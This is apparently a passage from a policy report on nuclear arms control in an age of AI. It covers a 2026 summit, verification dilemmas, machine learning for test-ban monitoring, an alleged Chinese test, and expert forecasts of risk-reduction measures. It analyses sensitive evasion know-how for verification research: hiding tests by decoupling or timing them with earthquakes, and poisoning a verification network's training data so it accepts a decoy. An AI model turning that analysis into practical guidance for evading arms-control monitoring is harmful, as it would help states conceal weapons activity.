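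Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their statement. Three of its four points concern the UN, fuel supplies and international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no limits on weapons and no date for the talks. Putin acknowledged that the declaration had no ambitious goals and was not binding, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

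Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared at their 1985 meeting that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." All five recognised nuclear powers repeated the sentence in January 2022, the month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so another repetition is weak evidence that relations will improve.

Trump's comments that morning were more informative. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes him as saying that when he asks China to stop building, the Chinese ask whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. If those came out of the American stockpile of 3,700, the United States would still have 1,700, nearly three times as many as China. Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. That might mean China is now willing to discuss terms, or the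 request for 2,000 might be the same demand with a specific number.

### Why inspection can be dangerous

States rarely agree to stop arms races, even though these are expensive and often leave neither side safer. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the obstacle is often inspection. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that their findings would help their government attack, and often no level of inspection meets both requirements. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in the arms races between the two world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War.

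China has built about 320 new silos for long-range missiles, and outsiders do not know how many contain one. If half of them do, an attacker that wanted to aim two warheads at every missile would need 640 warheads, because it would have to target all 320 silos. If inspectors had found out which silos were empty, the attacker would need only 320 warheads. An inspection that proved China had no more than 160 missiles in its silos could therefore halve the number of warheads needed to destroy them.

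New START largely avoided this problem. Each country already knew where the other's silos were, and inspectors counted warheads on submarines in port without learning where the submarines patrolled. Both countries also had so many weapons that a few extra facts about one base would have been little help to an attacker.

AI could make the problem worse if software can combine an inspector's notes with years of satellite images to predict where mobile launchers are hidden, because a state could then safely reveal less. States that depend on secrecy to protect a small force have the most to fear from this. The same kind of software could also ease the problem by letting governments verify more from a distance, so that inspectors would not need to see as much.

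### Balancing three arsenals

Two rivals can settle on equal numbers, as the United States and Russia did at 1,550. With three, equal limits leave each country facing twice its own force if the other two combine. Suppose the United States insists on having at least as many weapons as Russia and China together, while Russia insists on having at least as many as the United States. If U, R and C are the three arsenals, then

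U ≥ R + C and R ≥ U

Together these require R ≥ R + C, which is impossible unless China has no weapons at all.

Putin's demand to include Britain and France follows similar reasoning. Adding their 515 warheads to the American stockpile raises the total from 3,700 to 4,215, much closer to Russia's 4,400. France's planned increase will therefore make a purely US–Russian limit harder for Russia to accept.

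This arithmetic is a problem only for governments that want parity. Three governments that each wanted only a second-strike capability could agree on unequal limits. Washington would be hard to persuade, because it has long favoured damage limitation.

A treaty with three members also has more ways to fail. A crisis over Taiwan could end limits between the United States and Russia, and one over Ukraine could end those with China. Each member would also have to show its forces to two rivals instead of one.

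### Why China stays out

China mainly argues that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Its officials say those two countries have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first. At the NPT conference, China's disarmament chief called the American proposal for multilateral talks an attempt to shift those responsibilities onto others.

This argument is convenient for China, but it has merit. A freeze at present levels would fix China's stockpile at about a sixth of America's. An equal limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China deploy more than twice as many as it now has in total, so it would not stop the build-up that worries Washington. The argument will weaken if China passes 1,000 warheads, though China would then also have more to give up.

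China ties nuclear talks to wider politics as well. American and Chinese officials discussed arms control in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in 2024 in response to American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. It is unclear what the United States would offer in return for limits on Chinese weapons. The Federation of American Scientists suggests trading away the more ambitious parts of Golden Dome. That would address a real Chinese concern, because a missile defence too weak to stop Russia's arsenal might still stop the Chinese missiles that survived an American first strike.

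### Did politics end the treaties?

One reading of this record is that the treaties collapsed because of bad relations between states, and that AI is a secondary matter. Most of the evidence fits this reading. No state cited AI as a reason for leaving a treaty. Russia suspended New START over Ukraine, China broke off talks over Taiwan, and the review conference failed because of a sentence about Iran.

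American and Russian negotiators used to keep arms control fairly separate from other disputes, though never completely. The US Senate did not ratify the SALT II treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Russia now openly rejects this separation. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said in February 2026 that talks would require "far-reaching shifts" in overall American policy towards Russia.

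But bad relations do not always prevent treaties. The United States signed the ABM Treaty while it was fighting North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was arming. It signed New START less than two years after Russia's war with Georgia. Technology also contributed to the end of several treaties. The United States left the ABM Treaty to build new missile defences, and it cited a new Russian missile as its reason for leaving the INF Treaty.

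The absence of AI from the record is also weak evidence about the future, because states made most of these decisions before armed forces had much AI. If AI made mobile launchers easy to track, a state that relied on them might refuse inspections even when relations were good. Politics explains the timing of the losses well, but it is a poor predictor of what states will let inspectors see in the 2030s.

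### AI as a way back to agreements

Perry World House is more hopeful, arguing that concern about AI has created momentum for cooperation that nuclear diplomacy lacks, and that negotiators could use that momentum to reduce nuclear risks. Armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement made now would not be out of date within months. Private companies develop much of the technology, and some of their testing standards are public, so an agreement could cite those standards more easily than secret military programmes. Perry World House also wants proposals that China might accept.

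The best evidence for this view comes from 2024. China suspended nuclear talks with the United States that year, but Presidents Xi and Biden also agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments could still agree about AI's role in nuclear weapons when ordinary arms control had stalled.

The record since then is discouraging. Russia would not accept even a sentence on human control at the NPT conference. The Shenzhen declaration does not mention AI, although Trump said he and Xi had agreed at their separate meeting that AI guardrails would be good. The 2024 statement may also have been easy to make because it limited no weapons and neither government can check whether the other is keeping to it.

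Perry World House acknowledges that governments like to keep their options open while a technology is new. Its point about slow adoption also applies less to software upgrades for existing sensors. An agreement on AI in nuclear command would do little to reassure a state that mainly feared a rival had used software to find its submarines.

AI could still give officials a reason to meet regularly, and some may then move on to harder subjects. The dialogue that the three leaders promised in Shenzhen is an early test of this. If it produces only another statement on human control, AI will have helped keep diplomats talking without bringing them closer to agreeing on limits. An exchange of information that each side could check would be much better evidence for Perry World House's view.

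## Tests of machine learning for verifying nuclear agreements

Governments that refuse inspectors may still accept remote monitoring. Machine learning could make this monitoring more precise, because it can search far more recordings and images than analysts have time to examine. Researchers have tested it most thoroughly on the nuclear test ban, where a global network has gathered data for decades. They have much less data on launchers and warheads, and most of it is secret or simulated.

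### From ground motion to a list of events

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network is already running. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), counts 307 working facilities out of a planned 337. They record seismic waves, underwater sound and low-frequency sound in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive material. The CTBTO says the network can identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

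Seismometers usually record an underground nuclear test as ground motion, and software has to pick that signal out of background noise. The standard program reports a detection when the latest few seconds of shaking are much stronger than the average over a longer period. A neural network can instead learn the shape of an arriving wave from examples that analysts have marked, which may help it detect signals barely above the noise.

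Other software then links detections at several stations to one event by finding a place and time that would explain when the waves reached each station. Many errors arise at this step. The stations are far apart, so unrelated signals sometimes happen to fit a single event.

Since 2018 all the network's analysts have used a machine learning program called NET-VISA for this step, alongside an older program. NET-VISA compares two explanations for a set of detections, that an event caused them or that they are unrelated. Every week it updates its probabilities using the last 60 days of analyst-confirmed events. Between July 2018 and July 2019, the older program found 70 per cent of the events in the analysts' final bulletin and NET-VISA found 86 per cent, so NET-VISA missed less than half as many. NET-VISA did little to reduce false events. About 53 per cent of the events it reported did not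 appear in the final bulletin, compared with 56 per cent for the older program, though some of these were real events too small to qualify.

Ali, Qorbani and colleagues report in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* that analysts saved 4.6 per cent more events, or about seven more a day, after they started using NET-VISA. This is a before-and-after comparison, so improvements in the network could explain part of the increase. A separate evaluation, *Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association*, found that NET-VISA was generally better than the older program but missed some events that the older one caught, which is a reason to keep running both.

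NET-VISA also assigns a lower probability to events in places with few past earthquakes, where a secret test might happen. For North Korea's nuclear test in February 2013, this lowered the score by only 12.7 points, and the total was still 821.5. The same penalty might matter more for a tiny test that only a few stations recorded, because its score would be much lower.

### Filtering out false events

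Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, tested software that rejects false events before analysts see them. They used 587,407 automatically generated events from 2013 to 2023, of which experts had rejected 58 per cent. Their main idea was that an event is probably false if it was supposedly strong enough for a nearby station to detect, but that station was working and detected nothing.

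Cohen and colleagues kept the final year of data, with 61,658 events, for testing. The table shows the results for each model when it is set to keep 95 per cent of real events. The last column is based on the assumption that 58 per cent of the events in the test year were also false.

| Model | Can analysts follow its reasoning? | False events rejected | False events left in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
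| Basic features, such as depth and number of stations | Yes | 30% | About 25,100 |
| Basic features plus scores for fit with physics | Yes | 59% | About 14,700 |
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | Not easily | 72% | About 10,200 |

Using an explainable model would therefore leave analysts with about 4,500 more false events a year, or 12 a day. The extra work may be worthwhile, because a government accused of a secret test will demand to know why the software flagged the event. A larger problem is that every model in the table would also discard about 1,280 real events a year. Nearly all would be small earthquakes, but the models would be more likely to discard a small nuclear test than a large one. It would be safer to use the software only to decide which events analysts examine first.

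Cohen and colleagues kept an event's location out of the final decision. Location would have been a useful clue, but a government that knew the software was more likely to flag events in certain places could have tested a weapon where the software was likely to dismiss it. The models learned from analysts' past decisions, so they may repeat analysts' mistakes.

### Earthquake or explosion?

Once analysts confirm that an event is real, they identify its cause. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which mainly produces compressional waves. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves. This difference is clear for large events but often unclear for small ones, because their shear waves may be too weak to measure.

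Mark Hoggard of the Australian National University and his colleagues developed a mathematical method for telling explosions from earthquakes. In a test on events from the western United States, it correctly classified 99 per cent of explosions and 98 per cent of earthquakes, according to the science magazine Eos. The region is unusually favourable for such a test because it has many seismic stations and a long record of nuclear tests in Nevada. Hoggard says no single method has been completely successful.

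Even very accurate software would produce many false alarms for people to review. Analysts confirmed 42,782 events in 2013. If software wrongly labelled 1 per cent of them as possible nuclear tests, people would have to review about 430 a year, more than one a day. At the 2 per cent error rate for earthquakes in the western United States, the number would be about 860. As with missile warnings, nearly every flag would be false because real tests are so rare.

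The software would also flag mine blasts, because they are explosions too. Radioactive gas can prove that an explosion was nuclear, but only if it escapes from the underground chamber.

### Explosions hidden by earthquakes

In 2012 a US scientific report concluded that an earthquake could not hide the signal of an explosion. Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory challenged that conclusion in 2025. According to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025), their detectors found a buried explosion of 1.7 tons 97 per cent of the time in ordinary noise, but only 37 per cent of the time when an earthquake happened within 100 seconds and about 250 km of the explosion.

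Few recordings contain both an explosion and an earthquake, so the Los Alamos team scaled down recordings of real explosions in Nevada to imitate smaller ones and added them to earthquake recordings from two months of 2019. The team used real recordings because too little is known about the high-frequency waves from small explosions to simulate the explosions from scratch.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025) gives two conditions for hiding a nuclear test behind an earthquake. The explosion has to be so small that only one group of sensors can detect it, and no radioactive material can leak out. An earthquake would rarely hide a test by chance. If ten suitable earthquakes a day occurred near a test site, an explosion at a random time would have only about a 2 per cent chance of falling within 100 seconds of one. A government that waited for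 an earthquake before testing would have much better odds.

The Los Alamos detectors compare new signals with recordings of known ones and do not use machine learning. A neural network trained on overlapping signals might do better. Researchers could test one on the same combined recordings, but they would need real explosions at other sites to find out whether the result applied outside Nevada.

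### The allegation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct US accusation that China had violated its test-ban obligations. DiNanno also said China was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had hidden its testing by "decoupling", or setting off a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves.

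China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

On the day of the accusation, the CTBTO said its stations had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). Eleven days later, it said its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500-tonne level, but that the data were not enough to determine their cause.

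Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, put the magnitude at 2.75. Arise News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* reports that he ruled out mining and a natural earthquake and called the event a "singular explosion". That description is hard to reconcile with the CTBTO's estimate that its two events were about 60 km apart. However, location estimates for such weak signals can be far off, and both signals may have come from one place.

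The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also found a small signal from the Lop Nur region, where China used to test nuclear weapons. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as in an explosion, but NORSAR noted that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station records them. NORSAR's finding is the best independent evidence available, but it neither confirms nor refutes the allegation.

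Decoupling could explain why a militarily useful test looked so small. A 2012 US National Academies report, cited by Liang, estimates that a cavity in hard rock reduces the apparent yield 20 to 40 times. A 300-ton test would look like a test of about 8 to 15 tons. Tests of 100 to 1,000 tons can help improve weapon designs, while smaller ones are useful mainly for safety and for simple low-yield weapons. But according to the same report, a tester would find it hard to predict how much the cavity would muffle the explosion.

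Better algorithms could locate the two events more precisely and search years of old recordings for similar signals. Recordings of past tests at a known site may allow the network to detect new explosions there of only a few tons. If the search found the same signal repeatedly at one tunnel, natural earthquakes would be a less likely explanation.

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion imitated the kind of test China is accused of. Such experiments provide badly needed examples for training software, but no algorithm can recover a seismic wave that no station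 recorded. Nor can an algorithm determine from ground motion alone whether an explosion was nuclear, because conventional and nuclear explosions produce such similar seismic signals. That similarity is also why conventional explosives can stand in for a nuclear device in these experiments.

More data from China would help more than better software. In a 2020 report quoted in TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, the US government complained that China often blocks data from the network's stations on its territory. Yeaw also said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

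The treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, suggests that until then, nuclear-armed states consult one another about activities at their former test sites. American and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss the allegations, according to Arms Control Today.

Most governments could not check the American analysis. NORSAR could because it has its own sensors and experts. The CTBTO shares its data with the treaty's signatories and planned to give them NET-VISA under an open-source licence, which would help smaller countries reach their own conclusions. These countries would still need trained analysts and would lack the secret intelligence that the United States may be relying on.

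### What inspectors could measure at a test site

Very small nuclear tests may leave no useful seismic signal, but they leave radioactive debris. The five recognised nuclear powers broadly interpret the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as allowing experiments with plutonium and conventional explosives, as long as no self-sustaining chain reaction occurs. These experiments often take place underground, inside steel vessels.

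de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, examined whether inspectors could estimate the energy of such a test by measuring gamma rays outside the vessel. The difficulty is that inspectors may not know the thickness of the vessel, the amount of plutonium or the date of the test, all of which affect the reading. The researchers simulated 66 million readings with different combinations of these unknowns and trained software on them. Its estimates of the yield were off by an average of 12.4 per cent.

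The software could also determine whether a test had exceeded an agreed limit. With a limit equivalent to 10 kg of TNT, it misclassified a 13 kg test as within the limit 2 per cent of the time and a 9 kg test as over the limit 13 per cent of the time. A yes-or-no answer would give inspectors less information about the weapon than a yield estimate, so a host might accept it more readily. The software worked almost as well with only the 20 or so of its 82 measurements that were most informative for each limit, which would let the host reveal even less.

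The present rule, which bans tests with a self-sustaining chain reaction, is harder to check than a limit on yield because the gamma rays depend on how much energy the test released. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues say a test with a yield above a few tens of grams of TNT must have broken the rule, but a smaller one may or may not have. They suggest that their method could support a treaty based on a yield limit. During the test-ban negotiations, the United States proposed a limit of 1.8 kg of TNT and Britain proposed 45 kg.

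All these error rates come from simulations that assumed debris spread evenly over the inside of the vessel. Real debris may be less evenly spread, and a host could remove or contaminate it. The simulations also covered only measurements taken between a month and a year after the test, so inspectors could not simply apply this software to an event from June 2020. The countries that carry out such experiments could check the method on their own vessels without letting anyone else in.

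### Counting silos and launchers without inspectors

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed "inspections without inspectors" as a partial substitute for the New START inspection visits, which have ended. Countries would count each other's weapons by satellite and cooperate to make this easier, for example by opening a silo's hatch on request as a satellite passed overhead. START I similarly let each side ask the other to display mobile launchers in the open. Machine learning could compare the images with earlier ones and alert analysts to new construction or missing vehicles.

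Satellites could not replace everything inspectors did. An image of an open silo may show a missile inside, but not how many warheads the missile carries.

Random sampling could reduce the danger that verification helps an attacker. Suppose China has missiles in 160 of its 320 new silos and agrees to open any 20 that the United States picks at random. If ten are full, American analysts can be 95 per cent confident that the total is between about 90 and 230. If 60 silos are opened and half of them are full, the range narrows to about 125 to 195. The analysts would still not know which of the other silos were full, and China could move its missiles afterwards.

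Counting launchers also requires much less accuracy than attacking them. If software has a 95 per cent chance of finding each of 100 mobile launchers, independently of the others, it will usually find between 91 and 99, which is close enough to detect a large violation. The chance that it finds all 100, as an attacker would need, is only 0.6 per cent. Verification can use images several days old, while an attacker needs to know where a launcher is now.

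The overlap between verification and targeting is a more serious problem over the long run. Each time a country displays a launcher, its rival gets a labelled image of a real one, and the rival could use hundreds of these images to train software to find launchers in a crisis. Countries could limit this risk by agreeing to use blurrier images that are sharp enough to count vehicles but hide the details that distinguish a launcher from a decoy.

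Decoys create another conflict. A state that fears a first strike wants its decoys to look real, but they may then be counted as launchers in satellite images, making the state appear to have broken the limit. It could avoid this by telling its rival which launchers are decoys, but the decoys would then be useless.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

A treaty that limited stored warheads would need a way to prove that an object was a real warhead. Radiation measurements could do this, but they could also reveal the design. In 2014 American physicists proposed a "zero-knowledge" method, which proves that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

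Suppose a real warhead would add 600 counts to one radiation detector and 250 to another. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads the detectors with 400 and 750 counts. A real warhead then brings both to 1,000, so inspectors learn that the object is genuine but nothing about its design. A fake would usually produce unequal totals.

The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and inspectors choose at random which set to use on the object and which on a warhead they already trust. Each round catches a cheating host half the time, so the chance of escaping ten rounds is less than one in 1,000. The method still needs a trusted warhead, which inspectors might get by choosing one from a deployed missile.

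In 2025 scientists at the China Institute of Atomic Energy proposed combining a zero-knowledge method with deep learning. A neural network would classify an object as a warhead or not based on radiation that had passed through a screen designed to scramble information about the object's shape. They trained the network on simulated components.

A neural network may tolerate more variation between warheads than a direct comparison with one trusted example, but it is harder to trust. Real warhead measurements are secret, so the host would probably have to provide the training data. The host could use that data to make the network accept one particular decoy, and inspectors might never discover this by testing other objects. The trained network might also retain information about the warheads used to train it. A simple comparison of counts avoids both problems because each side can check every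 step.

### Searching for secret weapons programmes

International inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme do not know where it is or even whether it exists, and they largely missed Iraq's before 1991. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that monitoring concentrates on the production of uranium and plutonium because it requires large facilities or leaves detectable emissions, whereas a state may need only a small laboratory to assemble a weapon. AI can help by searching satellite images for unexplained heat and trade records for suspicious purchases, but states can disguise both.

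AI could also help a state hide a nuclear programme. Allison and Herzog worry that language models could replace some of the experts a programme needs, and that 3D printing could make its factories smaller and less visible. Their model compares an index of the ability to hide, which starts at 20, with an index of the ability to detect, which starts at 50. In the model, hiding improves quickly and smoothly because commercial demand drives it, while detection improves in jumps after crises.

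The model is intended as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast. Its results depend heavily on how fast detection and the ability to hide improve, and nobody has measured either rate. If detection gained 10 points every five years and the ability to hide doubled every three, hiding would overtake detection in about four years. If the ability to hide doubled every six years instead, this would take more than nine years.

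They have better support for their warning that useful detection software may go unused for years while agencies validate it and settle disputes over secrecy and sovereignty. The project that became NET-VISA began after a workshop in 2009, and it took until 2018 for all the network's analysts to be using it. The CTBTO already had the data it needed for that project, including thousands of confirmed events to test against. An agency looking for secret weapons programmes has only a handful of known cases, and a government building a weapon now may have learned from all of them.

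## Which risk-reduction measures keep their value in different AI futures

Governments can make nuclear war less likely without limiting any weapons, and some ways of doing so need no inspectors or treaty. Their benefits are hard to measure, so the main evidence is what informed people expect.

### What experts and superforecasters expect

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of expert opinion on nuclear risk. From March to August 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute, working with the Open Nuclear Network, questioned 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The median participant spent nine hours answering.

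The main question was how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent, and the median superforecaster said 1 per cent. A separate sample of 401 members of the public gave a median of 10 per cent. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1 to 18.5 per cent.

Participants worried most about conventional wars that could turn nuclear. The median participant thought fighting between the United States and Russia would roughly triple the risk, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would about double it. The median expert put the chance of such an invasion by 2030 at 25 per cent.

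By contrast, the median participant would not change the forecast if ballistic-missile submarines became easier to detect, even though much of the debate about AI concerns this possibility. This does not show that participants would ignore the loss of a second-strike capability, because submarines can become easier to detect without an attacker being able to find all of them at once. Participants who did expect an effect disagreed about whether it would raise or lower the forecast.

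Williams and colleagues then asked how much six policies would reduce the risk, and how likely governments were to decide on each within about three years. The table gives the median answers.

| Policy | Cut in risk (experts) | Cut in risk (superforecasters) | Chance of adoption (experts) | Chance of adoption (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
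| Fail-safe reviews in all nuclear-armed states | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Joint standard for AI risks in nuclear command, with a pause on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Test ban ratified by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty against producing more material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
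| All six together | 50% | 42% | – | – |

Smaller groups answered questions about particular rivalries. Ten experts on the United States and China thought regular high-level nuclear talks between the two would cut the risk by 25 per cent, as much as the crisis network, and gave such talks a 45 per cent chance of happening. Among 25 experts on Russia and NATO, the median estimates were that a successor to New START would cut the risk by 20 per cent and had a 20 per cent chance of happening.

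All these numbers are weak evidence. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within one to six months, while this question covers two decades. We also can't judge from past surveys whether experts are good at forecasting nuclear risk. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 specialists was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but that was the most likely outcome even if the estimate was right.

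The survey was also only in English, and few participants came from eastern Europe or East Asia. Williams and colleagues discarded at least one inconsistent forecast from 50 of the 151 participants. The survey closed well before New START expired. Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* describes a later article with the same medians, but that article uses the same survey, so it adds no independent support.

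The policy estimates are the weakest part, because nobody has seen how a crisis network of all nuclear-armed states would work in practice. More experienced experts expected policies to achieve less. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, because the experts and superforecasters both ranked the crisis network first.

### Seven measures in four futures

Participants gave a single estimate for each policy, covering all AI futures. A government has to choose its measures before it knows how AI will develop, so it should prefer those that still help if its guess is wrong.

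Four futures cover most of the possibilities. AI progress may slow, leaving forces and sensors much as they are. Several states may have powerful AI that gives none of them a decisive advantage. One state may pull so far ahead that its rivals doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear first strike. Finally, AI may speed up crises through faster weapons and reactions, while every state keeps its ability to retaliate. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence about false alarms, sensors and wargames.

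| Measure | AI progress slows | Several states hold powerful non-decisive AI | One state pulls far ahead | AI speeds up crises without changing the balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Useful | Useful | Limited, since the lagging state may not believe what it hears | Very useful if someone answers within minutes |
| Missile-launch notices | Useful | Useful | Useful against false alarms only | Very useful if warning crews get them at once |
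| Fail-safe reviews | Useful | Very useful | Useful against accidents only | Very useful |
| Moving away from launch on warning | Useful | Useful for states with survivable forces | Risky for the lagging state | Very useful |
| Agreements not to attack command systems | Some use | Useful but hard to check | Weak, since the leader gains most by cheating | Very useful if states keep them |
| Survivable forces | Useful | Very useful | Most needed, but may fail | Useful, because leaders can afford to wait |
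| Assurances that AI will not be aimed at second-strike forces | Little use | Some use | Most needed and least believable | Some use |

### Hotlines and launch notices

A hotline lets a government ask whether an alarming event is deliberate before it responds. The United States and China have a military crisis line, but Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that Chinese officials will not talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days.

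In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments. They were still developing the channel in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the channel and the related talks include no enforcement or verification and would not change the balance of AI power. She regards them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other.

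Such a channel could be used during an automated exchange between computer networks. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University worries that one country's defensive AI could react to suspicious activity and the other country could mistake the reaction for an attack. A call could establish that nobody had ordered the reaction.

Hotline equipment is cheap by military standards, but giving someone permission to answer is harder. A reply that takes two days might still clear up a cyber intrusion, but it would be too late for a missile, which lands within about 30 minutes. Governments could let duty officers confirm simple facts, such as that their side has launched nothing, without consulting the leadership.

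A denial sent over a hotline is worth little by itself, because a government would deny an attack whether or not it had ordered one. Facts that the other side can check, such as the planned path of a test missile, are worth more. Hotlines are least reliable when one state is far ahead and planning a surprise attack, because that state could use the line to reassure its victim. Some of Williams and colleagues' participants also feared that states would use a crisis network to sow confusion.

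States use launch notices to tell each other in advance when and where a test will take place, so warning officers can match what they detect to a known event. Russia has notice agreements with both the United States and China, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), but the United States and China have none with each other.

China's submarine missile test in July 2026 showed why the details of launch notification matter. *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026) quotes a US official who said that the states China notified had "only two hours' notice at best" and that some affected states had none. China replied that it had given advance notice and taken reasonable precautions. AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026) reports that the United States also complained that the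 notice lacked detail. The United States then joined 40 other states in a statement committing them to advance notice.

Norway gave weeks of notice before its 1995 rocket launch, but the message probably never reached the Russian radar operators. Two hours' notice would be enough if it went straight to the officers watching the radars. Sending launch notices in a standard format that warning software can read would therefore help more than sending them earlier.

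Advance notice of a missile test gives away little, because rivals would probably detect the test anyway. An attacker could disguise its first launch as a notified test, but one missile cannot disarm a large arsenal. Early-warning software should still check the number and paths of any missiles it detects during the notified hours, rather than dismiss them all as part of the test.

### Fail-safe reviews

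In a fail-safe review, a government searches its own nuclear forces for ways a fault, a human error or an intruder could cause a launch or a false belief that an attack is under way, and then fixes what it finds. The United States announced such a review in 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nuclear-armed states to carry out new reviews that cover AI.

Fail-safe reviews keep their value in more futures than most other measures do because a state can conduct them without a rival's consent and without revealing secrets to it. They also suit a period of fast technical change, as long as governments repeat them. A review that approved a warning system in 2026 would provide little evidence about the same system after a major software update in 2028.

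The main cost is acting on the findings. If a review had recommended a separate test computer for NORAD before the false alarm of 1979, it might have been denied funding, as NORAD's own request was.

These reviews do not prevent deliberate war, so some survey participants expected little from them. Others doubted that North Korea or Israel would take part. A review could also do harm if a spy stole the list of weaknesses before engineers had fixed them, or if it recommended replacing error-prone officers with software that fails in ways nobody has seen.

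### Waiting out an attack

If a state gives up launch on warning and waits out an attack before retaliating, a false alarm cannot cause a launch, however fast the crisis moves. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association urges the major powers to take concrete steps away from prompt retaliation. None of the three largest seems to be doing so, and China appears to be moving toward it.

The risk of waiting to confirm an attack before retaliating depends on how much of the force would survive. Silo missiles carry 400 of the roughly 1,770 deployed US warheads, or about 23 per cent. The United States could lose all of them and still retaliate from its submarines. China would find waiting harder, because it has noisier submarines and has put much of its new investment into silos.

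A change to a state's nuclear launch plans is easy to reverse and hard for a rival to verify. It still protects both states from the first state's false alarms. Storing warheads away from their missiles would be easier to verify, but in a crisis each side might race to put them back.

If one state pulls far ahead in AI, giving up launch on warning could do harm. A lagging state that waited for an attack to land before responding might have no weapons left to fire, and that might make the leading state more tempted to attack.

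A state can more safely wait before launching nuclear weapons if its forces can survive a first strike. To make them more survivable, it can send more submarines to sea, disperse its launchers or add backup communication links. If an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each submarine, it has a 59 per cent chance of finding all of them when five are at sea, but only a 35 per cent chance when ten are. The extra patrols need more crews and maintenance, and new submarines are among the most expensive and slowest weapons to build.

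Survivable forces fail if a rival discovers an unforeseen way to locate them, which is a reason to keep several kinds of force.

### Promises about what to leave alone

An agreement not to attack nuclear command systems would protect the links that leaders need to check an alarm, hold back their forces and end a war. It might also remove a temptation to use nuclear weapons. In the wargame with 115 teams, only teams that had a cyber weapon against the rival's nuclear command used them.

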